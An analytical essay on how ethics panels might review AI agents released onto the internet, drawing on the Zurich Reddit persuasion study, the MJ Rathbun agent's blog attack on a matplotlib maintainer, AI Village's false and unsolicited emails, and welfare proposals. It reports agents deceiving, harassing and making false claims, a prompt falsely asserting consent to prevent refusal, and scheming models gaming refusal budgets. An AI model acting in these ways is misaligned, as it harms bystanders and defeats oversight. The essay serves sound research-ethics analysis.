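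Many boards already do what SACHRP recommends, but the recommendation is only advice, and it concerns the review of research that involves human subjects. If a release experiment affects bystanders but has no human subjects, no board has to review it. The criteria for approval have not changed. In July 2026, the Justice Department's version, in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, still began with the requirement to minimize risks to subjects.

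### A university, a start-up and a hobbyist

Three operators might each give an agent $500, an email account and an online shop, and leave it to earn money for two months.

A US university team with a federal grant is clearly doing research, but whether that research has human subjects depends on what the team plans to record. If the team will report only the agent's earnings and decisions, it can argue that there are no human subjects, and many boards would probably agree. If it will also analyse how strangers respond when the agent begs for money, those strangers are subjects, and the team needs their consent or a waiver. A waiver requires, among other things, that the study pose no more than minimal risk. Even without the grant, the team might have to follow these rules, because most US institutions apply the same protections to all their research on people.

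This gives researchers a bad incentive, since the less they study the agent's effects on people, the less likely they are to face review. SACHRP's view weakens that incentive, because it holds that collecting information about people solely to check whether a study is exposing them to harm does not generally make them subjects. A team can therefore log complaints and losses without making everyone in the log a subject, though the Common Rule does not require it to keep such a log.

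A start-up funded by investors is normally outside the Common Rule, even if it publishes a paper and studies its customers closely. A federal research grant would bring it under the rule, because the regulation's definition of an institution includes private companies. A few states go further. Maryland, for example, extends the federal protections to all research on human subjects in the state, whoever funds it, but this still leaves out people who are not subjects. The start-up could also choose to pay a commercial review board for an opinion, but the board would begin with the Common Rule's definitions.

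An anonymous hobbyist has no grant, no institution and no written promise on file with the government. Running an agent to see what happens is probably not a systematic investigation in any case. Tally's operator would be in this position. Fraud laws and the terms of service of X or the payment company still apply, but they mostly take effect after something has gone wrong.

The three agents could send the same emails to the same people, but only the university's agent has much chance of being reviewed beforehand. It is also the one most likely to have trained researchers watching it.

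### Conference checklists

AI researchers usually encounter the question of human subjects on a form. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper. One item covers whether the paper describes the risks to study participants, whether the authors told participants about them, and whether a review board or its equivalent approved the work. Authors answer yes, no or NA. According to the instructions, NA means the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects. The Association for Computational Linguistics uses a similar form for its conferences, and authors who report no human annotators or participants can skip the question about ethics approval.

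For most papers about agents, NA is a fair answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), agents planned experiments on 200 simulated chemical reactions, where there was nobody to harm. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that searched the web for answers to benchmark questions, but they were mostly reading. Agents in a release experiment go further and post, sell and ask for money. The researchers can still answer NA in good faith, because the form relies on the same idea of a human subject as the Common Rule does.

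Other items on the NeurIPS checklist cover the work's possible harms to society and the safeguards for releasing models or data that people could misuse. These include some of the long-range effects that an American review board must ignore. But no item deals specifically with people the agent interacted with during the experiment. Authors also complete the checklist when they submit the paper, usually after the agent has finished running.

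### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An ethics committee reviewed a release experiment before it began. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds in real debates on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI-run accounts posted nearly 1,800 comments in more than 1,000 discussions, according to Synopsis, a University of Lausanne website. Neither the users nor the volunteer moderators knew that AI ran the accounts, and the forum banned undisclosed AI.

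404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the accounts posed as rape survivors, as someone who worked with trauma patients, and as Black people opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate AI system read each target's posting history and guessed the person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics to help make the comments more persuasive. The researchers' instructions to that system falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, presumably to keep the model from refusing.

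The researchers found that their AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters, according to *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), a Horizons interview with the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators made it public in late April 2025.

Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had considered the plan a year earlier, in April 2024, as one of four studies and the only one with AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers broke the platform's rules and informed nobody until the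 end. They later argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on bots.

The committee could not have made the researchers comply. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that its assessments are recommendations with no legal force. This is partly due to Swiss law. According to the committee's guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the national law on human research covers research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. Researchers in those fields must apply to a separate cantonal committee. Studies that collect only data on behaviour normally fall outside the law, so a persuasion experiment on thousands of strangers needed less permission than a small study that collected saliva.

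The committee also lost its connection to the researchers. The university told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment only afterwards. But according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university was standing by its approval and the principal investigator had received a warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether she should investigate the university or individuals. The ethics opinion had no condition that would have made it lapse when the researcher left the university that issued it.

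A US board would have had a stronger basis for intervening. The researchers were studying how users reacted, so the users were human subjects. The exemption for harmless interventions would not have applied, because the users had not agreed in advance to take part, and the board could have waived consent only if the study posed minimal risk. If the Common Rule covered the study, the board's refusal would have been binding. But a researcher who left the university and continued without federal money could have avoided a US board's oversight in much the same way.

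Even a stronger committee might have missed the worst impersonations. Hurst told Horizons that she would have required permission from the moderators and a debriefing that let users withdraw their data, but she admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. A reviewer could have caught the problem without predicting those roles by asking what the accounts were forbidden to claim about themselves.

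Afterwards, Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish. The university opened an investigation and said the committee intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments began. The University of Zurich's guide from September 2025, five months later, mentions neither AI nor online communities, though applicants also complete a separate checklist that may mention them. The guide requires researchers who deceive participants to explain the deception as soon as data collection ends. It also lets researchers register a group of studies together for up to four years and decide for themselves whether a later change is large enough to need a new application.

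### The Facebook study

The best-known earlier case failed at a different point. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer of their friends' cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. People who saw fewer cheerful posts then wrote very slightly gloomier posts themselves. When Facebook and two academics with ties to Cornell University published the results in 2014, many people were angry that nobody had asked the users for permission.

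The study clearly had human subjects, but Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Cornell's review board decided it did not need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment and the academics had seen only the results. This division left the part involving people outside any board's authority. A university could divide the work the same way today by letting a start-up release the agents and then analysing the logs.

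According to Swissinfo, Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way, and it set up an internal review process. Facebook owned the platform, so it could end the experiment for every user at once. The Zurich researchers did not have that power on Reddit, and Reddit's managers and moderators could not stop an experiment they did not know about.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

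The European Union's AI Act avoids some of these problems because its duties depend mainly on what an AI system is for, not on who funds the work. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. At first sight, release experiments seem to be this kind of testing.

The detailed rules are much narrower. Article 60 was written for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or help the police. A company that wants to test one of these on real people, outside a supervised "sandbox", has to meet conditions that include the following:

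- It submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which must approve it. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved.
- It registers the test, and is either established in the EU or has a legal representative there.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
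- Qualified people oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- The company reports serious incidents, and suspends or ends the test if it cannot deal with them immediately.

Article 61 also requires consent from each subject. Before taking part, subjects must receive clear information about the test's purpose, its length, and their right to refuse or to leave at any time. The company must keep a dated record of their consent. There is a limited exception for law enforcement.

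Article 60 of the EU AI Act is a better template than the Common Rule in several respects, above all because it sets a fixed time limit and requires that people be able to undo what the system does. But it does not require a plan, a time limit or consent for testing an agent that writes essays, sells guides or issues tokens, because such an agent is not on the Annex III list. The Act still covers the test in principle, and it requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A university team might be exempt even from this requirement, since Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

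The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed little about this. They postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, companies have less reason to use Article 60, because permission to test a system before it meets the requirements is of little use when those requirements don't yet apply. The European Commission's proposal for the amendments also extended Article 60 to high-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys, but an agent with a wallet and an X account falls under neither that category nor Annex III.

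Some release experiments could still qualify. An agent that hires people might fall under the Annex III heading for employment if its operator intended it to select among applicants. The operator could easily ask each applicant for consent, since applicants come to the agent and expect to fill in forms. But the Act defines a subject as a person who takes part in the test. If the agent had its new employee post fake reviews of a rival's shop, the rival would not be a subject and would have no more say than the 300 buyers have under the Common Rule.

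## Who is the subject when nobody has enrolled?

Release experiments can harm bystanders, the systems bystanders share, and perhaps the agents themselves, none of which have enrolled. Protecting bystanders is the easiest to justify, because agents have already caused some of them real trouble. A shared system, such as a market or a volunteer-run software project, can suffer even when no single person loses much. Whether anything can harm an agent is an open question.

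### An agent attacks a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. According to jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which reprints the opening of his first account, people download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. The volunteers were struggling to review a surge of poor AI-written code, so they had begun to require that any new code have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change.

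In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered matplotlib a small performance improvement. Willison (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was responding to a task marked as a good first issue. After Shambaugh closed the request, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him as a gatekeeper. It also left him a comment that linked to the post and ended with "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

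In a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh pieced together what had happened. Activity records from GitHub, which hosts the project's code, showed the agent working day and night for 59 hours. The agent published the attack eight hours into that period.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement reprinted by The Shamblog, the operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the platform OpenLife also used, and the operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Day to day, the operator guided the agent with short messages such as "you respond,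 dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator has not explained why the agent was left running for six days after the attack.

The operator had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking, but no comparable precaution protected anyone else.

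The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The file also contained an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote it. He thinks the answer matters less than people assume, since easy, untraceable harassment is bad either way, but it does matter for review. A rule that a person must read anything the agent publishes about a named individual would have stopped a careless operator, but a malicious one would have approved the post.

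Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew how these agents worked, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. Even so, a reporter at Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, and the site retracted the article. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token within two hours of the story spreading widely, probably an opportunist with no link to the operator.

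### The AI Village emails

The AI Village project has caused milder harm to more people. Sage, a US charity, has run it every weekday since April 2025, giving a group of agents their own computers and email accounts and usually a new goal each week. In Christmas week the goal was to do random acts of kindness.

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the project's public logs to reconstruct what followed. On Christmas Day, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. It found an email address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in a code change record, and about six minutes later sent him several paragraphs of praise. He was the third recipient in half an hour. Pike wrote that he could not remember the last time he was this angry. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's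 own summary of the week, counts hundreds of such emails and mentions complaints from two other developers. By contrast, a member of the open-education group OEGlobal, writing in *Tagged for OEG Connect*, seems to have treated an email from GPT-5 mainly as a reason to look at the project.

The organisers had some warning. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, from November 2025, describes two weeks in which agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing falsehoods, to charities and games journalists. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, declined to use a benefits calculator that one agent had built, but agents later claimed in emails that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The post originally gave 300 as the number sent, and that figure still circulates.

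The organisers did not tell the agents to stop sending unsolicited email until 26 December, after Pike complained. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, admitted to Willison that they should probably have done it sooner. A simple stopping rule, such as "pause outreach if agents make false claims to strangers", would have ended the emails a month earlier.

### Why individual consent fails

Informed consent requires a researcher to know in advance who will take part. The AI Village organisers did not know that their agent would write to Pike, and the agent selected him only shortly before writing. An email asking people to consent to an agent's emails is also itself unsolicited, so it can cause the annoyance it was meant to prevent.

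An agent can harm bystanders who never deal with it, by publishing something about them or misleading their employer. It may also harm people for turning it down. Shambaugh declined the agent's contribution, and the agent attacked him for it.

Computer scientists have faced this problem before. Someone who studies malicious software on hijacked computers, for example, cannot ask the owners of a million machines for permission. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the three Belmont principles to computing research and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. This fourth principle covers legal compliance, openness about methods and accountability. The report advises reviewers to consider whether research could harm people, and not only whether it has human subjects. Its principle of respect for persons also extends to people whom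 the research affects but does not target.

Shambaugh was probably not a human subject under the Common Rule. The Menlo Report comes close to what a panel would need, because under it he is a person whom the work affected and to whom the researcher owes some consideration. But the report is only guidance, and it doesn't say exactly what researchers must do when they can't get consent.

### Disclosure and opting out

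The least demanding substitute is to tell people that they are dealing with an agent. The email Pike received did this, and included the model's name, the project's name and web address, and a notice that the project publishes all conversations by default. Disclosure did little to placate him, because he objected to getting the email at all.

The disclosure also misled some people about who was responsible. The agent signed as Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw people blaming Anthropic, which makes the model but had nothing to do with the experiment. Rathbun's case was worse, because people could tell it was an agent but not who was running it. A useful disclosure would name the person or organisation responsible for the agent and give an address where someone will read complaints and can stop the agent the same day.

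Disclosure would have ruined the Zurich experiment on Reddit, but it would hardly matter to a study of whether an agent can pay its own bills. It also has a practical drawback. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender claimed to be an agent with a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise it to $10, and complained that when it declared itself an agent, websites blocked it just as firmly as if it had kept quiet. Schneier allows that a person may have been behind the email. Even so, if honest agents gain nothing by identifying themselves, operators have a reason to hide them.

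*From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, notes that Pike himself designed Mark V. Shaney more than four decades ago. The program posted generated text to an online discussion group for single people and fooled many readers into thinking a person had written it. That experiment was less ethical than AI Village by the standard of disclosure, but it involved only one program in one group and did not send each reader a personal letter.

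Opting out is better suited to repeated contact, since it protects nobody from the first message. If each of the 5,210 iLands agents active on X wrote to ten strangers, 52,100 people would have to opt out, possibly from each agent separately. Opt-outs would need a shared list that every reviewed experiment checks before an agent writes to anyone. Some communities have improvised their own ways to opt out. Another email to Schneier, also from a self-described agent, reported a survey of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. The survey found that eight of the 257 sites that required an application had put instructions in the form to trip up bots, one of them in invisible characters.

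AI Village eventually adopted a stricter rule. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that an agent must now submit the recipient and text of a message before contacting a person or posting on a site meant for people. Staff approve the message only if it offers "substantial value" to the recipient. This test is stricter than a review board's, since a board can approve a risk to one person for the sake of knowledge that helps others. Agents may still reply freely to people who wrote first, and may contact agents outside the project, though people presumably read some of those agents' messages.

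The rule is only an instruction, and an agent with a browser could get around it by opening another email account, as Willison notes. It also concerns messages to people, so it may not cover a post about someone on an agent's own blog, which is what hurt Shambaugh. A charity that runs about 15 agents for 20 hours a week can read their messages, but a company with thousands of agents would have to sample them. Even so, human approval of outgoing messages is practical for a small release experiment. It takes a few minutes per message and would have prevented most of the harm in both cases.

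### Permission from the host

Many release experiments take place in a community with rules and someone in charge. The operator can ask that person, or at least read the rules. Matplotlib already had a policy requiring a human in the loop when Rathbun arrived. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, another open-source project, also requires one. Contributors must read everything an AI has written for them before asking anyone else to review it, and they remain fully accountable for it. A panel could treat such a published policy as a standing refusal and require operators who want an exception to get it in writing.

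The best argument for this comes from a study that didn't involve AI agents. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. They sent its maintainers a few "hypocrite commits" under false names. These were changes that fixed a minor bug while helping to create a serious one. They planned to warn the maintainers as soon as anyone accepted a change, and to supply a correct version. None of the flawed code entered Linux.

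Wu and Lu argued that they were studying the process for accepting changes, not the people who ran it. They did not ask their university's review board beforehand, and the board later decided that the study was not human research. In April 2021, after the same group submitted more dubious changes, a senior maintainer banned contributions from the entire university. Volunteers rechecked more than 400 of its past contributions and found that most were fine. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper.

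The board's decision may well have been right under the Common Rule, but the rule leaves out harm to a shared system. No single maintainer lost much, but together they lost many hours of scarce expert time and became more suspicious of newcomers. Release experiments draw on the same limited supply of attention. An agent that submits one mediocre change wastes perhaps 20 minutes, but matplotlib's volunteers had to deal with a flood of them, which took time away from work that millions of people rely on. Shambaugh also describes the attack on him as an "influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". If maintainers begin to accept code to avoid public abuse, everyone who uses the software is less safe.

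Wu and Lu thought that advance warning would spoil the test. Companies that hire people to attack their own security solve this by telling only a few managers. Wu and Lu could have asked one or two senior Linux maintainers to approve the plan, watch the submissions and block anything dangerous. The same arrangement would work for an agent study that has to be kept secret from ordinary members of a community, though those members would still be deceived.

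A host can only give permission for what happens on its own platform. Matplotlib could have welcomed Rathbun's code without agreeing to a blog post about Shambaugh, which appeared on the agent's own website. A host's interests may also differ from its members'. A site that earns money whenever someone launches or trades a token has a reason to admit more agents like Spore.fun's, even if its members lose money on them. Some shared systems have no host, so nobody can give permission for everyone who uses email or trades on Solana. Experiments on those systems need built-in limits, such as a cap on messages per day or a ban on selling tokens to the public. Someone on the panel will also have to speak for the people who use such systems.

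### Debriefing and compensation

In studies that deceive people, researchers normally explain the deception afterwards. Bystanders deserve at least that much. AI Village already comes close by publishing full transcripts, which let Willison establish to the second when an agent had found Pike's address and when it had sent the email. Shambaugh can only estimate the odds of different explanations, because the operator shared the personality file and some recollections but no logs of the agent's activity. A panel should require operators to keep complete logs from the first day, since nobody can recreate them after something goes wrong.

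Debriefing helps people who were deceived more than people who lost time or whose reputation suffered. The plan from the start was to give the Linux maintainers an explanation, but it did not make up for their wasted work. Writing to everyone who scrolled past an agent's post would bother more people than the post did. A public notice would be enough for them, with direct messages for people the agent misled, named or took money from.

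Compensation works only if someone can find the operator and the operator has money. Rathbun's operator was anonymous. For large losses, the operator should arrange a deposit or insurance before release, scaled to how much outsiders could lose. Small losses of time are harder to compensate, because sending payments to 300 people for three minutes each would cost more than the payments themselves. Paying the host would make more sense. An operator who wants to test an agent on an open-source project could fund a day of a maintainer's time. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested a cruder version, a $100 fee for every change an agent submits. Another reader wondered whether some agent would extort the money from people.

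### A review board for the agents?

One proposal would also extend review to the AI systems in an experiment, through something like an IRB, probably as an internal or voluntary policy. It gives two reasons. First, AI systems might turn out to have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Second, developers might one day want to offer an AI whose goals differ from theirs something in return for cooperation, and an AI that knows researchers habitually lied in experiments would have little reason to believe the offer.

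If experiments required a model's consent, the model might refuse many that developers need to make AI safe. One compromise is a refusal budget, which lets a model turn down a small share of experiments, such as 1%. With 1,000 planned experiments, the model could refuse 10. If 10 experiments cause nearly all the suffering, an honest model can avoid nearly all of it, and the researchers lose only 1% of their studies. But if the model is a schemer, meaning it hides its real goals, and only 10 experiments would expose it, it will refuse those 10. So the budget works only if the suffering is concentrated in a few experiments and the safety value is not, and it is very unclear whether that is true.

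In other versions, experimenters would interview many copies of a model and either cancel the experiment if too many refuse or go ahead with only the copies that agree. But scheming copies could coordinate their refusals, and it is unclear whether selecting the willing copies counts as consent.

The proposal has two further parts:

- Welfare monitoring: automated monitors would watch a model's behaviour or internal activity for signs of distress or a wish to leave, and alert a person when the signals are strong enough. Ideally that person would not belong to the team running the experiment.
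- Limits on deception: researchers would not offer a model a deal they do not intend to honour. The author doubts that a ban on all deception is workable, because a model that knows it is in a test may behave well only for that reason.

The author tentatively argues that current models seem unlikely to have morally important interests, that any suffering may come mostly from ordinary use rather than experiments, and that heavy paperwork would slow safety research. The author makes no confident proposals and mainly asks that people work on the question early.

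The proposal was written for laboratory experiments, but agents released on the open internet have an audience and can use a show of distress to ask for money, as in the pleas to Futurism. Agents have also begun emailing researchers about their own consciousness, according to Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario*. If a panel treated such messages as evidence of suffering, it would reward operators whose agents complain most movingly. Monitoring a model's internal activity would be harder to game, but most operators rent their models from a company and cannot observe that activity.

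The author suggests that researchers might promise never to deceive a model about whether it is acting in the real world. This promise would serve the interests of both agents and bystanders. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may treat real people as characters, so a panel has good reason to insist on the promise even if agents have no welfare.

### Replace, reduce and refine for software that can be copied

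The committees that review animal research may be a better model here than the IRB, because they don't require the subject's consent, which is the hardest part of the proposal. But each of their three Rs (replacement, reduction and refinement) changes when the subject is a program that anyone can copy.

In animal research, replacement means using cells or a computer model instead of animals. For agents, it could mean using a simple script wherever the question does not depend on intelligence. Spore.fun's developers could have studied snipers with a script that launched worthless tokens on a replica of the market. Replacing the public with a simulation protects bystanders but not the agent, which has much the same experience, if it has any, whether the strangers are real or not.

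Reduction requires a unit to count, and the right unit isn't obvious. OpenLife had six agents, but each woke thousands of times, and a researcher could have paused one and started 50 identical copies. Philosophers disagree about whether two identical minds having the same experience count twice. Reducing the number of agents may also make it harder to protect the public. To find out whether Spore.fun's Adam and Eve disagreed because of their memories or by chance, a researcher could put the same question in private to 50 copies with Adam's memory and 50 with Eve's. If Adam's copies nearly all said no and Eve's nearly all said yes, memory would be the likely cause. That experiment would use 100 more agents but involve no bystanders, which is preferable while the welfare of agents remains so uncertain.

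Copying helps most with refinement. An animal's death is final, but an operator can stop an agent, store its memory and instructions, and start it again years later. For agents like OpenLife's, whose memories are mostly text, storage costs almost nothing. An operator could also leave out the threat of death where the study does not need it. This might reduce bad behaviour towards people, since pressure to survive is a plausible cause of it. The stored copies need some protection, because anyone who obtains one could release it again.

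### Does welfare belong in the review?

AI companies disagree about whether the subject deserves attention. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases and that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban does not apply to research, so an operator who could describe a cruel release as an experiment might be exempt.

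Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). His reason is that a model will become very hard to control if its developers tell it during training that its welfare matters.

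The second argument does not depend on the first, and it deserves an answer even from people who think AI systems might suffer. It is mainly an objection to what developers teach models. A panel that asks an operator to store an agent's files after a shutdown teaches the agent nothing, although an agent with a web browser could read the panel's rules. The objection is stronger against OpenLife, whose researchers deleted the instruction against self-preservation, and strongest against giving agents a right to refuse shutdown. An operator could also use such a right as an excuse, claiming that it would be cruel to switch off an agent that was bothering strangers and making money.

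Another, more ordinary objection is that a panel has limited time, and any time it spends on the possible suffering of agents is taken from Shambaugh. The welfare part of a review should therefore be short, but it should still be included, because the useful measures take little effort and the panel will be reading the plan anyway. The panel could cover most of it by asking whether the study needs to threaten its agents with deletion and what happens to their files at the end. Neither answer should ever delay a shutdown. If an agent is harming people, the operator should stop it at once and consider its interests afterwards, since its files will still be there.

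## What should a panel ask before a release?

Before approving a release, a panel needs to know what the agents could do to people who never agreed to deal with them. An operator can usually explain that in a few pages if the form covers the right things. Sara Jordan, a public administration scholar then at Virginia Tech, designed a committee for this kind of work in 2019, when hardly any software had its own money. Her idea of grading experiments by risk remains more useful than the definition of risk she gave.

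### Jordan's committee

Jordan would have the committee decide only how likely a project is to harm people, animals, the environment or national security, and what kind of harm it might cause. The committee would not judge whether the technology will work or whether AI research is worthwhile in general.

Jordan prefers the biosafety model partly because IRBs have no detailed scale of risk, so two boards can apply the same principles and make very different demands of the same study. She thought this would be a particular problem for AI, whose researchers are unevenly spread across states and countries. Biosafety committees start from a list that matches kinds of experiment to levels of review. They can also send hard cases to a national body, and many already review research that others could misuse as a weapon. Jordan still borrows from the other boards by giving her committee a short statement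 of principles like the Belmont Report and including people who work closely with AI systems, whom she calls robot veterinarians.

The biosafety scale has four risk groups. NIH (2024) sorts microbes by how badly they harm a healthy adult and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Microbes in Group 1 do not make healthy adults ill, while those in Group 4 are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot treat. Jordan's groups for AI likewise combine the severity of the harm with the chance of correcting it:

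- Group 1 systems pose no threat to anyone's welfare or ability to make decisions. Her example is a game that predicts how well a player will do and adjusts itself.
- Group 2 systems could interfere with people to a limited extent if nobody takes precautions in time. Autocorrect might make people worse at spelling, and diagnostic software might make doctors worse at diagnosis.
- Group 3 systems could interfere significantly with people's decisions, welfare or sense of self, so developers should build countermeasures alongside them. Jordan suggests machines that bond emotionally with people, as in the film *A.I.*
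- Group 4 systems could do irreparable harm, and countermeasures are a distant prospect. A superintelligence that replicates beyond human control would belong here.

A parallel scale for autonomous systems runs from robot vacuum cleaners to humanoid robots and mostly measures how dependent their users might become.

Neither scale suits release experiments very well. Both concern what AI does to people's minds and habits, and neither mentions money. Spore.fun's agents might have landed in Group 2, despite what happened to the people who bought their tokens. Jordan's levels of review are more useful because they also consider where a system will act. She adapted them from the six categories in the NIH Guidelines:

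| Level of review | Example in biology | Jordan's example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Local committee and national body both approve | Making a microbe resistant to a drug needed to control it | Deploying a system with no way to correct it or without several independent kill switches |
| Local committee approves, with national advice on containment | Cloning genes for the most lethal toxins | Deploying a self-replicating system in a loosely controlled, networked environment |
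| Local committee approves, together with another board | Putting engineered genetic material into a person | Testing an adaptive algorithm on monitored volunteers |
| Local committee approves before the start | Testing engineered microbes on animals at the second containment level or higher | Testing a new autonomous product with no human or animal contact |
| Researcher notifies the committee | Altering rodents at the lowest containment level | Reverse-engineering an existing system in a laboratory |
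| Exempt | Buying rodents that already carry the changes | Buying a commercial AI system to study it |

The second row of Jordan's table describes Spore.fun fairly well, though the table was published five years before Spore.fun launched. The last row has become a loophole, because most operators now rent a commercial model, and someone who gives one a wallet to study its behaviour could claim the exemption. The table also has no rule for a project that fits two rows. A panel would need the same rule as the Guidelines, which require a project that fits any of the three strictest categories to follow the rules for that category, even if it also fits a milder one.

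Jordan proposes that local committees refer projects in Groups 3 and 4 to a federal committee. Her model was the national committee that held public hearings on difficult genetic research, but NIH ended that committee's review of individual gene-transfer studies in April 2019, a few months before she published. Referral still exists in a simpler form. For experiments in the top category, NIH publishes the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment, and then its director decides. For the category below, NIH staff set the containment conditions after consulting outside experts. A comment period would suit release experiments because the maintainers of a software project could object before an agent arrives.

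She also wants a public registry of projects, like those for clinical trials, listing where each project takes place, how long it will last and who is paying for it. She answers the objection that companies have trade secrets by pointing out that drug companies have them too and still register their trials. A registry of release experiments would also let someone who received a strange email look up the agent and find the person responsible for it. But it could help people who want to exploit the agents. Snipers were already watching Spore.fun's wallets, and a published launch schedule would have made their work easier. The registry should therefore list the operator's name and a contact address from the start, but it can withhold details that strangers could exploit until the study ends.

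### The biosafety rules are changing

The April 2024 version of the Guidelines was still in use in September 2026, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. NIH released a draft replacement on 19 August, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the present categories will probably apply well into 2027.

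The draft would replace the six categories with three broad levels. CITI Program, which provides research ethics training, explains that the riskiest work would need approval from both NIH and the local committee, most other work would need approval from the full local committee, and some low-risk work could go to one member or a small group. The current Guidelines forbid such delegated review, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). A panel for release experiments would need delegated review from the start, because few hobbyists will wait a month for a committee to review an agent with $100.

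The draft would also apply to more kinds of research. For nearly 50 years the Guidelines have covered only engineered genetic material, not ordinary disease-causing bacteria. The draft would cover both, because both can make people ill. A panel that reviewed only language models or blockchains would make the mistake that NIH is now trying to correct.

The biosafety draft covers laboratory work and excludes deliberate release outside containment, such as a field trial. Biosafety committees mostly review experiments that are meant to stay indoors, so a panel can borrow their system of grades but needs another model for the release itself.

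### What the application should contain

Jordan's form covers the research team, the system, the people who will interact with it, the expected risks and benefits, the duration and location, network access, security, conflicts of interest, plans for publication and possible misuse. That is a good start, but it leaves out much of what went wrong in earlier releases. A panel should require an operator to cover ten subjects:

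- **Purpose.** The operator states the question and what result would answer it. "To see what happens" gives nobody a reason to stop.
- **Why a closed test would not do.** The operator identifies which part of the question depends on strangers and rehearses the rest in private.
- **Money.** This includes the starting balance, any later top-ups, what the agents may sell, and the most that outsiders could pay them. OpenLife's basic income is the reason to ask about top-ups.
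- **Accounts.** For each email, social media, hosting and payment account, the panel needs to know who is legally responsible, who can recover the password, and whether the provider allows agents.
- **Replication.** The operator states how many copies may exist at once and on whose machines. The default should be none.
- **Permitted self-modification.** An agent might be free to edit its notes, need permission to edit its instructions, and have no access to its spending limit.
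- **People likely to be reached.** The operator estimates how many people the agents will contact each day, says how the agents will identify themselves, and lists the rules of any community they will enter. Children and people in distress need a separate answer.
- **Monitoring.** The plan names who reads the logs, how often, and at what hours nobody is watching.
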